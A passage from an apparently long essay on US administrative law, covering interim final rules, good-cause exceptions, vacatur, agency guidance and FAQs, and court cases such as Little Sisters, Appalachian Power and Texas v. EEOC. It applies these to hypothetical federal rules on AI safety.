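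The Supreme Court reversed this. The interim rules had contained everything that the APA requires in a proposal, and the departments had followed the remaining steps before the final rules took effect. The departments did not have to call the interim rules proposals, and even if they did, the omission had harmed nobody. Judges may not add procedures that Congress left out, so they may not ask whether officials had kept an open mind. Because the Court could uphold the final rules on these grounds, it did not decide whether the departments had had good cause in 2017.

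*Mack Trucks* and *Little Sisters* are consistent because the first concerned an interim rule and the second concerned final rules. In *Mack Trucks*, EPA argued that its interim rule should survive because a properly proposed final rule was on the way, and the D.C. Circuit answered that this would excuse every mistake in every interim rule. A court can therefore strike down an interim rule issued without good cause at any time before the final rule replaces it, but a final rule that meets the APA's requirements can still stand. In practice, an agency can issue a legally doubtful interim rule, use it as the proposal for the final rule, and lose little if no court stops it in the meantime.

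Judges can still strike down the final rule as arbitrary, and Justice Alito expected Pennsylvania and New Jersey to argue that when their case returned to the lower courts. An agency also takes a risk if it changes its mind too much, as EPA did with its engine criteria.

*Little Sisters* may also affect ordinary rulemaking. If the APA's text sets the maximum procedure that judges can demand, several duties that rest mainly on court decisions are open to challenge. Hickman and Thomson (2023) list the duty to disclose the data behind a proposal, the duty to answer significant comments, and the requirement that the public could have foreseen the final rule. Without those duties, notice and comment would be faster and agencies would have less reason to avoid it, but the public would benefit less from it.

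### What judges do with a defective rule

The APA requires courts to "set aside" agency action taken without the required procedure, but judges disagree about what this means. Some vacate the rule, while others prefer remand without vacatur because it avoids disruption, though some judges believe the APA does not allow it. A court may also suspend a rule only for the people who sued. Raso cites a study of 61 D.C. Circuit opinions, 28 of which left unclear whether the rule was still in force.

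Since 1993 the D.C. Circuit has decided whether to vacate a rule by weighing how serious the agency's mistake was against the disruption that vacatur would cause. Skipping notice and comment counts as a serious mistake, so the court usually vacates. In *Mack Trucks* it vacated EPA's rule while admitting that this would have little practical effect because a final rule was so close. In 1980 the Ninth Circuit found that EPA should have taken comments before it classified areas as meeting or failing air quality standards, but it left the classifications in force because the Clean Air Act could not work without them. The remedy can matter more than the ruling on good cause, because an agency that loses but keeps its rule in force has time to take comments and repair the rule while regulated companies still have to comply.

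### How often agencies skip comments and how often anyone sues

Agencies issued about a third of major rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010, and GAO examined 123 of these closely. In 84 of them, the agency cited a statute in which Congress had authorised it to skip the proposal, dictated the rule's content, or set a deadline that left too little time for a proposal.

Agencies invited comments on 77 of the 123 rules. They neither replied nor issued a follow-up rule for 26 of these, some of which had an economic effect of a billion dollars a year or more. In one, an agency defined a "pre-existing condition" for the Affordable Care Act, received 4,627 comments and published no response. Only 51 of the 123 rules, about 41%, went through the whole sequence of interim rule, comments and reply. This matters more after *Little Sisters*, because an agency that never issues a final rule leaves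 the interim one unrepaired. GAO found that agencies often improved the rule when they did respond. It asked the White House budget office to encourage agencies to respond to comments, but the office saw little benefit in issuing guidance.

Raso counted 26,683 rules that agencies finished between 1995 and 2012 and found that they had skipped the proposal for 52% of them. He then looked for court decisions over the same years on whether an agency had skipped it lawfully, and found 156. The agencies won 105, or 67%. He describes litigation risk as a product:

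litigation risk = chance of a lawsuit × chance of losing it × cost of losing

His counts give rough estimates of the first two terms. Agencies issued about 13,850 rules without a proposal, and courts considered about one challenge for every 89 of them. Agencies lost a third of those cases, or about one for every 270 rules. Raso adds that courts vacated the rule at least 45% of the time, which can only refer to the cases agencies lost. On that reading, courts vacated about 23 rules in 18 years, or one in 600.

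These odds may reassure an official who wants to skip comments on a minor rule, but they don't show that the other rules were lawful. Most rules matter to few people, and a minor one, such as a correction to a form, is unlikely to be challenged in court. Cases that reach a decision are also unrepresentative, because people with weak claims rarely sue and agencies may back down when the claim is strong. Some interim rules expire, or a final version replaces them, before a judge can rule. If the threat of a lawsuit persuades agencies to take comments on their riskiest rules, the rules they issue without comments will be the legally safer ones.

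Raso found some evidence that agencies respond to the threat of lawsuits. EPA and the FCC issued 9% of rules but accounted for 67% of the challenged rules in a sample of 282 cases from 1994 to 2004. EPA skipped the proposal for 45% of its rules and the FCC for 15%, both below the average. Raso warns that he did not check how many of their rules qualified for an exception. His other comparison is weaker. Agencies avoided the analysis of effects on small businesses for more than 92% of rules, and they are rarely sued over it. But the statute requires this analysis only for rules that go through notice and comment, so an agency that skips comments avoids it automatically. For over half of all rules, the missing analysis may therefore be no evidence of how agencies respond to the threat of lawsuits. An interim rule can save an agency the work of this analysis as well as the work of handling comments.

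The average odds are a poor guide to AI rules, because a rule that costs large developers money or delays their products would be more like an EPA emissions standard than a typical federal rule. Large developers can afford to sue. Even if one holds back to stay on good terms with its regulator, its competitors may sue, as Navistar's did.

### Repealing rules without comment

Repealing a rule normally requires notice and comment too. But according to the Congressional Research Service, some new Presidents have begun by freezing their predecessor's regulations, and agencies have often relied on good cause to carry out the freeze. President Trump went further in an April 2025 memorandum, *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*. He told agencies to look first for rules that conflict with ten recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Loper Bright*, and to repeal those that are unlawful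 on their face without taking comments, where good cause allows it.

The memorandum relies on two of the three grounds. Its claim that keeping an unlawful rule is contrary to the public interest repeats EPA's mistake in *Mack Trucks*, because the legal test is whether taking comments would harm the public. Its other claim, that comments are unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal, is stronger, but only in clear cases. Comments cannot change the result if the Court has struck down the rule or one just like it. But officials may be wrong when they have only concluded that the reasoning of a decision on power plants also undermines their own rule on something else. The D.C. Circuit held in 1982, in *Consumer Energy Council of America v. FERC*, that people should have the chance to tell officials they are wrong.

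The memorandum has not changed what judges require for new rules. In September 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration cited fatal crashes when it issued an interim final rule that stopped most foreign nationals without permanent residence from getting commercial driving licences. The challengers argued, among other things, that the agency lacked good cause to skip advance public comment. In November the D.C. Circuit suspended the rule after finding that the challengers were likely to win, in part because the agency had not explained how the rule would make the roads safer. The agency considered public comments and issued a final rule in February 2026.

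For AI, the memorandum matters mainly for how rules are repealed. If courts accept its reasoning, a new administration could repeal an AI safety rule as quickly as an earlier administration issued it, by concluding that the rule exceeds the agency's powers. Developers would then have less reason to spend money on complying.

### Two invented AI rules

Suppose Congress has given an agency clear power to set safety rules for AI models, so only the procedure is in doubt. Government testers discover that several widely used models can take over a type of industrial controller found in hundreds of water treatment plants. The plants need four months to replace the faulty software. Developers can block the behaviour with a filter in a few days, but one of them refuses. The agency issues an interim final rule that gives developers ten days to install a filter. The rule expires after six months, and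 the agency invites comments for 60 days.

This emergency rule has a good chance in court. The agency can say what the danger is, whom it threatens and when it will end. It can show that the harm could easily occur before a comment period closes, which the FCC could not do in *Sorenson*, and it has already tried a voluntary request. The danger resembles others that courts have accepted, such as threats to aircraft. The public interest ground may apply as well, because attackers would learn of the weakness from an ordinary proposal months before anyone had to fix it. To use that argument, the agency would have to keep the details out of the published rule or warn the developers privately first.

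Developers could still challenge the rule by arguing that the tests were flawed or that the filter also blocks legitimate security research. Judges would probably defer to the testers on the technical facts, but they would be less forgiving if the agency had known about the weakness for most of a year. The Supreme Court allowed HHS two months, but four justices would have counted the department's delays against it. The agency would also weaken its case if it used the emergency to add an unrelated duty that could wait for comments, such as annual safety reports.

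Now suppose the same agency issues a general safety standard as an interim final rule. Every developer whose models exceed a compute threshold must test them for a list of dangerous abilities and file a safety plan. The agency argues that AI moves too fast for notice and comment. METR's estimates support this, but they show only that capabilities are growing. The agency has not identified an injury that will happen during the comment period, or explained why this standard would prevent it.

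The argument would also excuse the agency from ever proposing an AI rule for comment, because if AI moves too fast for comments this year, it probably will next year too. The D.C. Circuit was guarding against this result when it said that interim rules issued for any plausible reason would swallow the comment requirement. The other grounds for skipping comments don't apply. A standard that large companies, researchers and the public all care about is not routine, and announcing a testing requirement does not help anyone evade it.

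Mark and Scher point to a weakness in this doctrine. They write that governments have usually acted after a disaster, as when the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after a mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon in 1956. If AI escapes human control, a response may come too late. An agency can show good cause more easily when it can already point to a danger, so the exception is least useful for preventing a danger that nobody has yet observed. Judges cannot easily fix this without accepting predictions in place of evidence, and an agency that did not have to test its predictions in public could use them to justify almost any rule. Congress should therefore decide whether to exempt preventive rules from public comment.

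An agency can close part of the gap by narrowing its rule. If a developer plans to release a model in March, and its own tests show that the model can help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, the agency can point to a specific danger and a date. It could require safeguards before any model with that ability goes on sale, and leave the general standard to an ordinary proposed rule.

Losing in court would also affect the two rules differently. A judge who doubts the reasons for the emergency rule may still leave it in force while the agency takes comments, because vacating it would expose the water plants again. A judge would have little reason to do the same for the general standard, since vacating it would put developers back where they were a few months earlier. Since *Little Sisters*, the agency could in theory issue the general standard anyway and rely on the final version to survive,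 but a court might vacate the interim rule before the final one is ready. EPA's engine rule was vacated after four and a half months, and agencies usually need much longer to finish a final rule.

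## Guidance and FAQs: what they can require and when courts strike them down

An agency that cannot show good cause for a general AI safety standard could post much the same text on its website as guidance, but everything in it would have to rest on a statute or regulation that already binds people.

Suppose a regulation requires AI developers to take "reasonable precautions" against the theft of model weights, and the agency posts an FAQ about it. In one answer, officials write that leaving weights unencrypted is not a reasonable precaution. This is an interpretive rule because it explains what they think the regulation already means, and if they sue a developer, they must still persuade a judge that the developer broke the regulation. In a second answer, they write that they plan to inspect the largest developers first. This is a policy statement, and it is lawful as long as they remain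 free to inspect a small developer instead. In a third, they write that every developer must file a security plan by 1 March. The regulation doesn't mention a plan or a date, so this answer creates a new duty, and the agency needed notice and comment, or an exception, to do that. A judge can strike down one answer and leave the rest of the FAQ in place.

Numerical requirements are especially hard to justify as interpretation. *Hoctor v. Department of Agriculture* (1996) concerned a regulation that required animal dealers to keep structurally sound enclosures. Department staff had decided in an internal memorandum that dangerous animals needed a fence at least eight feet high. Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit wrote that nobody could derive eight feet, rather than seven and a half or nine, from the regulation. An agency that read a compute threshold into the phrase "reasonable precautions"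 would face the same objection.

### How judges recognise a rule in disguise

Courts have had trouble separating guidance from legislative rules for decades, and one judge described the distinction as "enshrouded in considerable smog". The D.C. Circuit tried to clarify it in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987). Corn can contain aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould. Without taking comments, the FDA had set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion, above which a producer risked enforcement. Organisations and private citizens sued, partly because the FDA sometimes let producers dilute contaminated corn with clean corn.

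The judges asked whether the action level imposed obligations now, and whether it left officials free to decide each case. They gave some weight to the FDA's description of the level as a policy statement, but much more to the words the agency had used. Earlier cases had depended on whether an agency wrote "will" or "may". The FDA had written in its regulations that an action level could "define" when food was adulterated. It required producers to get exemptions, which would be pointless if the level were not binding. It had also announced in the Federal Register that corn above the level could not be shipped between states.

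The FDA pointed out that in court it would still have to prove that the corn was adulterated, and could not win just by showing that its contamination exceeded 20 parts per billion. The judges counted this in the agency's favour but held that it had bound itself. Its lawyer had conceded that it would struggle to prosecute anyone whose corn was below the level. Judge Kenneth Starr dissented on this point, arguing that a document was a legislative rule only if it had the force of law in later proceedings, and that this one did not.

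Starr's test is easier to apply, but it would let an agency control an industry with a number that no company dares to exceed. The majority's test makes an agency more likely to lose if it gives a precise answer and sticks to it, although companies find such answers most useful. The majority saw this danger and wrote that agencies could still publish guidelines for their staff if they did not treat those guidelines as binding.

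In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the D.C. Circuit looked beyond a guidance document's wording to the agency's behavior. States issue air pollution permits to power plants and factories, and EPA can block a permit. A 1992 EPA regulation required "periodic monitoring" in some permits. In 1998, two EPA officials signed a 19-page document that took a broad view of when states had to require more monitoring than existing standards did. Power companies and trade associations sued. EPA argued that the document was not binding but admitted that its position on the main legal question was settled.

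The D.C. Circuit held that guidance binds in practice if an agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and state officials to believe that it will reject permits that don't comply. EPA's guidance met this test. The court described a familiar pattern: Congress passes a broad statute, the agency writes broad regulations, and officials then add guidance until a few words have grown into hundreds of pages. The court set EPA's guidance aside because it had in effect broadened the 1992 regulation without amending it.

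Interpretive rules are often firmly worded because they state what officials think the law is. To decide whether such a document was really a legislative rule, the D.C. Circuit asked in *American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1993) whether the agency would have an adequate legal basis for enforcement without it, and whether it effectively amended an earlier regulation. If the agency needs the document to win its case, the document has legal effect of its own and is a legislative rule.

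The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, has been more willing to find that guidance is binding. *Texas v. Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* (2019) concerned 2012 guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination. The guidance covered employers that reject applicants with criminal records, a practice that the EEOC said excludes some racial groups more than others. It condemned blanket bans and described two screening methods that the EEOC believed would consistently satisfy the law. Texas, which excludes people with felony convictions from many state jobs, sued.

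The Fifth Circuit found enough mandatory wording, loss of staff discretion and safe harbours (assurances that a company which behaves in a certain way will not face action) to treat the guidance as final agency action. EEOC investigators could not accept a racially balanced workforce as a defence or clear an employer with a blanket ban. The government argued that EEOC cannot sue a state, because only the Attorney General can, but the judges answered that whether an agency's action is final cannot depend on who challenges it.

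Notice and comment could not have made this guidance binding, because Congress never gave EEOC the power to issue substantive rules under Title VII. The trial judge had barred enforcement only until EEOC took comments. The Fifth Circuit removed that condition and barred EEOC and the Attorney General from treating the guidance as binding at all, according to a summary by the law firm Manatt, *EEOC Can't Mess With Texas, Fifth Circuit Says*.

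*The Fifth Circuit Pushes Pre-Enforcement Review Too Far* (2019), a commentary in Verdict, said the decision was perhaps the furthest courts had gone in allowing challenges to agencies before any enforcement. The weakest part of the decision is its reliance on safe harbours. Companies ask for guidance largely to learn how to stay out of trouble, and under this reasoning an agency that tells them gives a judge one more reason to call the document a rule.

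### Why many challenges never start

Courts normally consider these questions only if there is a final agency action. The court decided *Soundboard Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018) on the first half of the finality test, whether the agency had finished deciding.

Soundboard software lets telemarketers talk to customers by playing recorded clips. In 2009 staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told one company in a letter that its robocall restrictions did not cover the technology. Complaints followed, and staff learned that some workers were handling several calls at once, which the company had not mentioned. In November 2016 staff withdrew the letter, said the restrictions did apply, and gave the industry six months to comply. A trade association sued, warning that many companies would have to shrink or close.

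The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case 2-1 without deciding whether the staff were right. The commissioners who head the FTC had never adopted the letter. The association could still ask them for an opinion, and they would have to vote before the agency could file a complaint. The majority reasoned that the letter's effect on the industry did not make it the FTC's final position, since otherwise a paralegal's personal opinion might count as final. It also worried that staff would give less advice if companies could sue over it.

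Judge Patricia Millett answered that staff had written 57 of the 59 advisory opinions on the FTC's website, so the association had little hope of hearing from the commissioners. The agency offered no internal appeal. Its staff had written that soundboard calls "can only be made legally" under the robocall restrictions, and companies that disagreed risked penalties. The FTC conceded that the staff's letter could help show that a company had knowingly broken the rules. Millett gives the more realistic account of the choice the companies faced, but the majority's reading fits the FTC's regulations, which treat staff advice and Commission advice differently. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in April 2019 (Mauro and Coyle, 2019, *Justices Won't Be Sounding Board on 'Final Agency Action'*).

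Winning on finality might not have helped the association much, because the trial judge had found the letter final and still upheld it as an interpretive rule.

Two years later the D.C. Circuit (2020) called finality a "seemingly labyrinthine question" and also dismissed a challenge to EPA guidance that state permit officials were free to ignore. An agency can therefore make its guidance hard to challenge by having staff sign it, wording it tentatively and leaving the decision to someone else. A company that disagrees can ignore the guidance and defend itself if the agency sues. If it complies, it may never get a ruling on whether it had to.

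### How much weight guidance carries

The Supreme Court has made judges less likely to accept an agency's reading of the law if a case does go ahead. It has also made it easier for agencies to change their guidance.

In *Perez*, the Supreme Court held in 2015 that an agency can change an interpretive rule by the same procedure it used to issue it. The Labor Department had advised in 1999 and 2001 that mortgage-loan officers should get overtime pay, in 2006 that they need not, and in 2010 that they should after all. The D.C. Circuit had required notice and comment before an agency reversed a settled interpretation of its own regulation. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement because the APA does not require notice and comment for interpretive rules.

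Agencies could partly make up for guidance's lack of legal force through *Auer v. Robbins* (1997), under which judges usually accepted an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation, even in an informal document. *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) kept this doctrine but narrowed it. Judges must first try every ordinary method of interpreting the text, and may defer only if the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous and the agency's reading is reasonable. The reading must also be the agency's official position, draw on its expertise, reflect its considered judgment, and not take regulated companies by surprise. An FTC staff letter would probably fail because the commissioners have not adopted it, which is also what protected the soundboard letter from review.

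*Loper Bright* (2024) ended *Chevron* deference, under which courts accepted agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. This changed less for guidance than for regulations, because courts had rarely given guidance that deference since *Christensen v. Harris County* (2000). They instead gave it weight according to how persuasive it was, under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), and they still do. The *Loper Bright* majority wrote that an agency's interpretation can be especially useful if the agency adopted it around the time of the statute and has kept to it since. An FAQ has neither advantage if officials posted it decades after the statute, to cover a technology Congress did not know about, and have since revised it.

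Before *Loper Bright*, an agency whose FAQ looked vulnerable could put the same interpretation through notice and comment and expect deference. Now the judge decides independently in either case, unless Congress gave the agency discretion over the question, for example by telling it to set "appropriate" standards. *Restoring Good Guidance Practices*, a study from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that wants less regulation, predicted before the ruling that agencies would use guidance more if *Chevron* was overturned. That is plausible because formal rules now give agencies less of an advantage, but their guidance is no safer in court than before.

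Guidance also gives limited protection to companies that rely on it. A judge can find that a favourable FAQ was wrong from the start, even if the agency never withdraws it. Private parties can also sue. Consumers sued telemarketers, who cited the 2009 soundboard letter as a defence. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a trial judge in a private lawsuit over junk faxes did not have to follow the Federal Communications Commission's reading of the statute. An FAQ carries less authority than a Commission order. A company may still show that it acted in good faith or lacked fair warning, which can spare it a penalty. Congress can offer more protection, as it did in the overtime statute in *Perez*, which protects employers who relied in good faith on certain written interpretations even if a court later rejects them. An AI statute could do the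 same, but an agency cannot give companies that protection against private plaintiffs by posting an FAQ.

### The Paycheck Protection Program

In March 2020 Congress created the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent roughly $800 billion to businesses during the pandemic and forgave loans that they spent mainly on wages. Congress told the Small Business Administration (SBA) to issue rules within 15 days and let the agency do so without first publishing proposals. Lending began on 3 April. The SBA ran the programme through interim final rules and an FAQ, written with the Treasury, that grew to about 70 questions. Officials wrote at the top of the FAQ that borrowers and lenders could rely on the answers as the SBA's interpretation, but added in a footnote that the document did not have the force of law.

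Each borrower had to certify that economic uncertainty made the loan "necessary" to support its operations. Many companies with other sources of money applied because Congress had suspended the SBA's usual test, under which a borrower must be unable to get credit elsewhere. On 6 April, in question 17 of its FAQs, the SBA told borrowers that they could rely on the rules and guidance available when they applied.

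The first round of money ran out within two weeks, and the press reported that restaurant chains and other listed companies had received loans. On 23 April the SBA added question 31 to its FAQ. Borrowers had to consider whether they could get enough money elsewhere without significant harm to the business, and a public company with substantial market value and access to capital markets was unlikely to be able to certify in good faith. If a company that had already applied repaid by 7 May, the SBA would treat its certification as made in good faith. The SBA could say it had only explained a word that was already there, but to a company that had relied on the suspension of the credit test, the answer looked like a new condition on money it had already received.

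The SBA extended the repayment deadline to 14 May and then to 18 May. On 13 May it added question 46, under which it would treat every borrower with a loan below $2 million as having certified in good faith. It said that smaller borrowers were less likely to have other sources of money and that it wanted to save its auditors for larger loans. Larger borrowers might be reviewed. If the SBA found that one had lacked an adequate basis for its certification, the borrower could repay and avoid further action by the agency.

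Under the reasoning in *Community Nutrition*, question 46 looks like a legislative rule, because the SBA set a threshold that appears nowhere in the statute and gave up its discretion below it. Yet few people could have shown that question 46 injured them, because borrowers below the threshold benefited. An agency therefore takes less legal risk when it uses an FAQ to relax a duty than to add one.

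In October 2020 the SBA announced a questionnaire for borrowers above the threshold, asking about their revenue, cash and payments to owners. The Associated General Contractors of America, a construction industry group, sued that December, arguing that the agency had adopted the form without proper procedure and was judging companies by what happened after they had certified. The SBA dropped the questionnaire in July 2021, after these borrowers had spent more than a year unsure what "necessary" meant for them.

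A related dispute shows the advantage of putting a decision in a rule. The SBA barred companies in bankruptcy from the programme and confirmed this in the April 2020 interim final rule that also contained the first repayment deadline. Bankrupt companies sued, and judges reached different conclusions. In December 2020 the Eleventh Circuit upheld the exclusion in *In re Gateway Radiology Consultants*, relying partly on *Chevron* deference. The SBA could not have expected that deference for an FAQ, and since *Loper Bright* it could not expect it for the rule either.

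### The web-tracking bulletin

HHS enforces the privacy rules under HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy statute. Many hospitals use outside companies' tracking tools on their public websites, which can record a visitor's IP address, a number that may help identify the person. In December 2022 HHS issued a bulletin saying that the privacy rules could apply when such a tool linked an IP address to a visit to a public page about specific conditions or health care providers. Two hospital associations and a regional health system sued in Texas. In 2024, days before its brief was due, HHS revised the bulletin so that the link counted only if the visit concerned the visitor's own health, and added that the document did not bind the public.

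In *American Hospital Association v. Becerra* (2024), Judge Mark Pittman of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas found that the revision had changed nothing in practice. Because a hospital cannot know why someone opens a page about dialysis, it would have to treat every visit as private health information. Pittman also rejected HHS's claim that it had only restated existing law, since HHS had never announced this reading before, other courts had rejected it, and federal health agencies were not following it on their own websites.

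HHS argued that no legal consequences would arise until it had investigated a hospital and brought a case. Pittman answered that speed limits bind drivers before the police stop anyone. He gave the disclaimer no weight, because HHS was telling hospitals how to act while telling them not to rely on what it said. Using the Fifth Circuit's factors, he found mandatory wording, a fixed agency position and a safe harbour. His reasoning on the safe harbour is too broad. Hospitals that followed the bulletin would avoid breaking the rules as HHS read them, but the same is true of nearly any guidance that explains how to comply.

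Pittman struck down the disputed part on the different and stronger ground that HHS had gone beyond the statute. HIPAA protects information that relates to a person's health and can reasonably identify that person. The visitor to the dialysis page might be a researcher or a relative, so the record of the visit does not show anything about the visitor's own health. Pittman therefore did not have to decide whether HHS should have taken comments, and taking them would not have saved its position. He issued the decision eight days before *Loper Bright* and still cited *Chevron*, but he found the statute too clear for deference to matter.

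The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas vacated only the disputed part of the bulletin and left the rest in force. Judge Pittman refused a permanent injunction because vacatur was enough to protect the hospitals. HHS added a note about the ruling to the bulletin, saying it was "evaluating its next steps", according to JD Supra's *HHS HIPAA Web-Tracking Guidance Takes a Step Back* (2024). It filed an appeal that August and withdrew it within days. For the 18 months before the ruling, hospitals had to choose between removing useful tools and risking an investigation.

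An AI regulator could easily repeat HHS's mistake, because old statutes rarely mention AI and an FAQ is a quick way to stretch a definition. The case also suggests that careful wording is of limited help, since HHS softened its text and added a disclaimer but kept the reading that the hospitals objected to.

### How often challenges succeed

Reliable figures on challenges to guidance are scarce, partly because there is no complete list of guidance to compare the challenges with. The nearest substitute is Raso's count of court decisions, in which agencies won about two-thirds of the time. But Raso started from a list of finished rules, and much guidance never appears on such a list. EPA, for example, had not published its monitoring guidance in the Federal Register.

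The best-known cases make agencies' record look worse, because lawyers remember *Appalachian Power* and *Texas v. EEOC* for the agency's loss. A success rate would also depend on how the researcher counted dismissals. In *Soundboard*, the FTC won, but no appeals judge decided whether its staff had needed to take comments. Most guidance is probably lawful and too minor to challenge in court. For guidance that would cost an industry a lot of money, where the case is heard may matter more than any national average. The Fifth Circuit treats staff instructions and safe harbours as strong evidence of a binding rule, while the D.C. Circuit has dismissed several challenges before reaching that question.

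### White House and Justice Department policy since 2019

Presidents have also tried to control guidance from inside the government. In October 2019 President Trump signed Executive Order 13891, which told agencies to put their guidance in searchable online databases and to write regulations for issuing it that let the public comment on significant documents. The Competitive Enterprise Institute counts 32 departments and agencies that issued these regulations. A companion order barred agencies from treating a breach of guidance as a violation in itself. In 2020 the Justice Department limited its own use of guidance through an interim final rule.

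President Biden revoked both orders on his first day in office in January 2021 and told agencies to rescind the regulations. The Justice Department did so that July with another interim final rule, and Attorney General Merrick Garland let its lawyers rely on guidance again where appropriate. HHS didn't finish until July 2022 because it first proposed the repeal and took comments. It argued that the procedures were a burden and slowed its work, and objected even to having to put a disclaimer on each document. The Competitive Enterprise Institute thinks HHS exaggerated the burden and ignored what public comments could add. It makes an exception for the FDA, whose guidance procedures it considers largely successful. Congress had put those procedures into a statute in 1997, so a new President could not remove them by executive order.

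In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's revocation of the 2019 order, without expressly restoring the order itself. On 5 February Attorney General Pam Bondi reinstated the Justice Department's ban on guidance that tries to create new obligations. Under the original version of this policy, developed in 2017 and 2018, government lawyers could not win a civil case merely by showing that a company had ignored guidance, but they could use guidance to show that the company knew what the law required.

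Other orders from early 2025 affect AI regulators more directly. One requires agencies to identify ten existing regulations for repeal for each new one they issue, and defines regulations broadly enough to include guidance. Another extends White House review to independent agencies such as the FTC and forbids federal employees from adopting legal interpretations, including in guidance, that contradict the President's or the Attorney General's. Agencies can still issue FAQs without public comment, but those FAQs may be subject to White House oversight.

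The administration's request that the Supreme Court curb vacatur could affect guidance as much as rules. Pittman doubted that the APA authorises vacatur, but he vacated the bulletin because that is the Fifth Circuit's usual remedy. Had he not, HHS could have kept applying it to hospitals that had not sued.

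## How officials and companies treat guidance in practice

Judges rarely examine how officials use guidance from day to day. They mostly check the document for words such as "must", which agency lawyers have learned to remove. Parrillo (2019), in *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, found only one appeals court decision that clearly rested on rigid official practice alone. To learn what happens outside court, Parrillo asked people who write guidance and people who receive it.

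### The 135 interviews

Parrillo spoke to 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, mostly for 60 to 90 minutes each and without a fixed list of questions. Of these, 26% worked for agencies, all as career officials. Another 48% came from industry and 19% from campaign groups and trade unions. He asked contacts at ACUS, which commissioned the underlying study, who knew about guidance, then interviewed those people and asked them for more names. He took this process furthest for EPA and the FDA, and specialists in those two agencies made up nearly half the total. The others knew about workplace safety, energy, farming, aviation, health care or banking.

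Parrillo's interviews are a good way to discover how something works when nobody has described it. They cannot show how often companies follow guidance or how often officials refuse exceptions, because the interviewees do not represent either group. The sample also favours people with Washington connections over, for example, small contractors who have never read an agency's guidance. Only 35 of the 135 interviewees worked for an agency at the time, but 58 of the others had done so before. Roughly seven in ten therefore had some reason to think well of officials' motives, which weakens the evidence for Parrillo's conclusion that bad faith is rare. His evidence on the pressures companies feel is stronger, because company lawyers, former regulators and consumer advocates often described them in the same way.

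### Why companies follow guidance they could ignore

Companies feel the most pressure to follow guidance when they need an agency's approval. A drug maker cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and may spend $100 million on studies before it applies. If it ignores the agency's published guidance on how to design those studies, it risks losing that money if the reviewer rejects its approach. The general counsel of GlaxoSmithKline told Parrillo that when the FDA says "jump" at this stage, companies ask how high. A trade association official said that companies almost always follow even draft guidance.

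The pressure to follow guidance grows with the value of the approval, the uncertainty about getting it, the cost of applying again and the agency's freedom to delay. Delay hurts carmakers more than paper mills, both of which EPA regulates. A carmaker cannot ship a new model until EPA certifies its emissions, so a slow answer can put it a year behind a competitor. A paper mill has to renew its permit every five years, but the old permit stays valid while EPA considers the application, so the mill has time to argue. Pesticide makers become less compliant once EPA has registered their product. Before registration, they do whatever studies the agency suggests. Afterwards, EPA can cancel the registration only through a lengthy proceeding, and an official said companies could then answer its requests with "thanks, we're not interested".

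Banks follow guidance largely because examiners keep coming back. Several agencies may supervise one bank, and a typical bank has a team on its premises for weeks about once a year. The rules are so complicated that examiners will always find something wrong, so the bank wants them to believe its mistakes are honest. A former senior Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that a document was "only guidance". In one case, an examiner faulted a bank based on an article he had written himself in the Federal Reserve's magazine, and the bank gave in. A former banking consultant thought a bank would drop a $10 million or $20 million line of business to avoid annoying its regulator, but might fight for one worth $100 million.

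There is some statistical evidence that companies benefit from building goodwill with regulators. Parrillo cites a study of EPA's policy of reducing penalties for companies that report their own violations. Companies that did so between 1993 and 2003 received fewer inspections afterwards, after the researchers controlled for other factors. Several lawyers thought the fear of retaliation by the FDA was exaggerated, and one said that reviewers would not know about a company's dispute with enforcement staff. Even if these lawyers are right, companies that expect retaliation will still comply.

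The people in a company who read guidance are often not lawyers. Drug and device makers have regulatory affairs departments, staffed mainly by scientists and engineers, whose job is to keep the FDA's trust. Federal sentencing guidelines have encouraged companies to hire compliance officers since 1991, and many banks and health care companies have them. The legal difference between a rule and guidance means little to many of these employees. The general counsel of one Fortune 500 company could not remember any colleague asking whether the company could decline to follow guidance.

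The last pressure is the risk of a single enforcement case. Parrillo describes four factors, which fit into a simple formula (the symbols are not his). A company gains by departing from guidance if

benefit of departing > *p* × (*c* + *q* × *s*)

where *p* is the chance that the agency detects the conduct and brings a case, *c* is what the case costs the company even if it wins, *q* is the chance that the agency or a court finds a violation, and *s* is the penalty.

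In health care, *s* can be enormous. The HHS inspector general bars 3,000 to 4,000 people and companies a year from Medicare and other federal programmes, and a hospital may close within weeks of losing them. Few providers will risk that, even if the chance is small. At the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, *p* and *s* are both tiny. An average employer can expect an inspection about once a century, and fines are often $3,000 to $5,000. Even if every inspection led to a $5,000 fine, the expected cost would be $50 a year, plus any cost of fighting the case or fixing the hazard. A former OSHA regional official said the average construction company or manufacturer follows the agency's guidance "not at all".

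Bad publicity can make up much of *c*, but mainly when the alleged victims are a company's own customers or investors. Studies of share prices found that companies accused of accounting fraud lost about seven times as much value as the penalties would explain, while companies accused of pollution lost roughly the amount of the penalties.

Only four interviewees gave judges' deference to agencies as a reason to follow guidance, even though the interviews took place before *Kisor* and *Loper Bright* weakened that deference. Those decisions may therefore have changed companies' day-to-day behaviour much less than they changed the law, since a company that needs a permit this year gains little from winning in court three years later.

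Where all the pressures to follow guidance are weak, an agency may need a binding rule to change what companies do. The FTC's consumer protection bureau sued about 25 debt-settlement companies for deceiving customers, but it had to prove each case from scratch, and many other companies carried on. The bureau's former head told Parrillo that the schemes collapsed only after the FTC finished a binding rule, because it could then win cases quickly.

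### Why officials refuse exceptions

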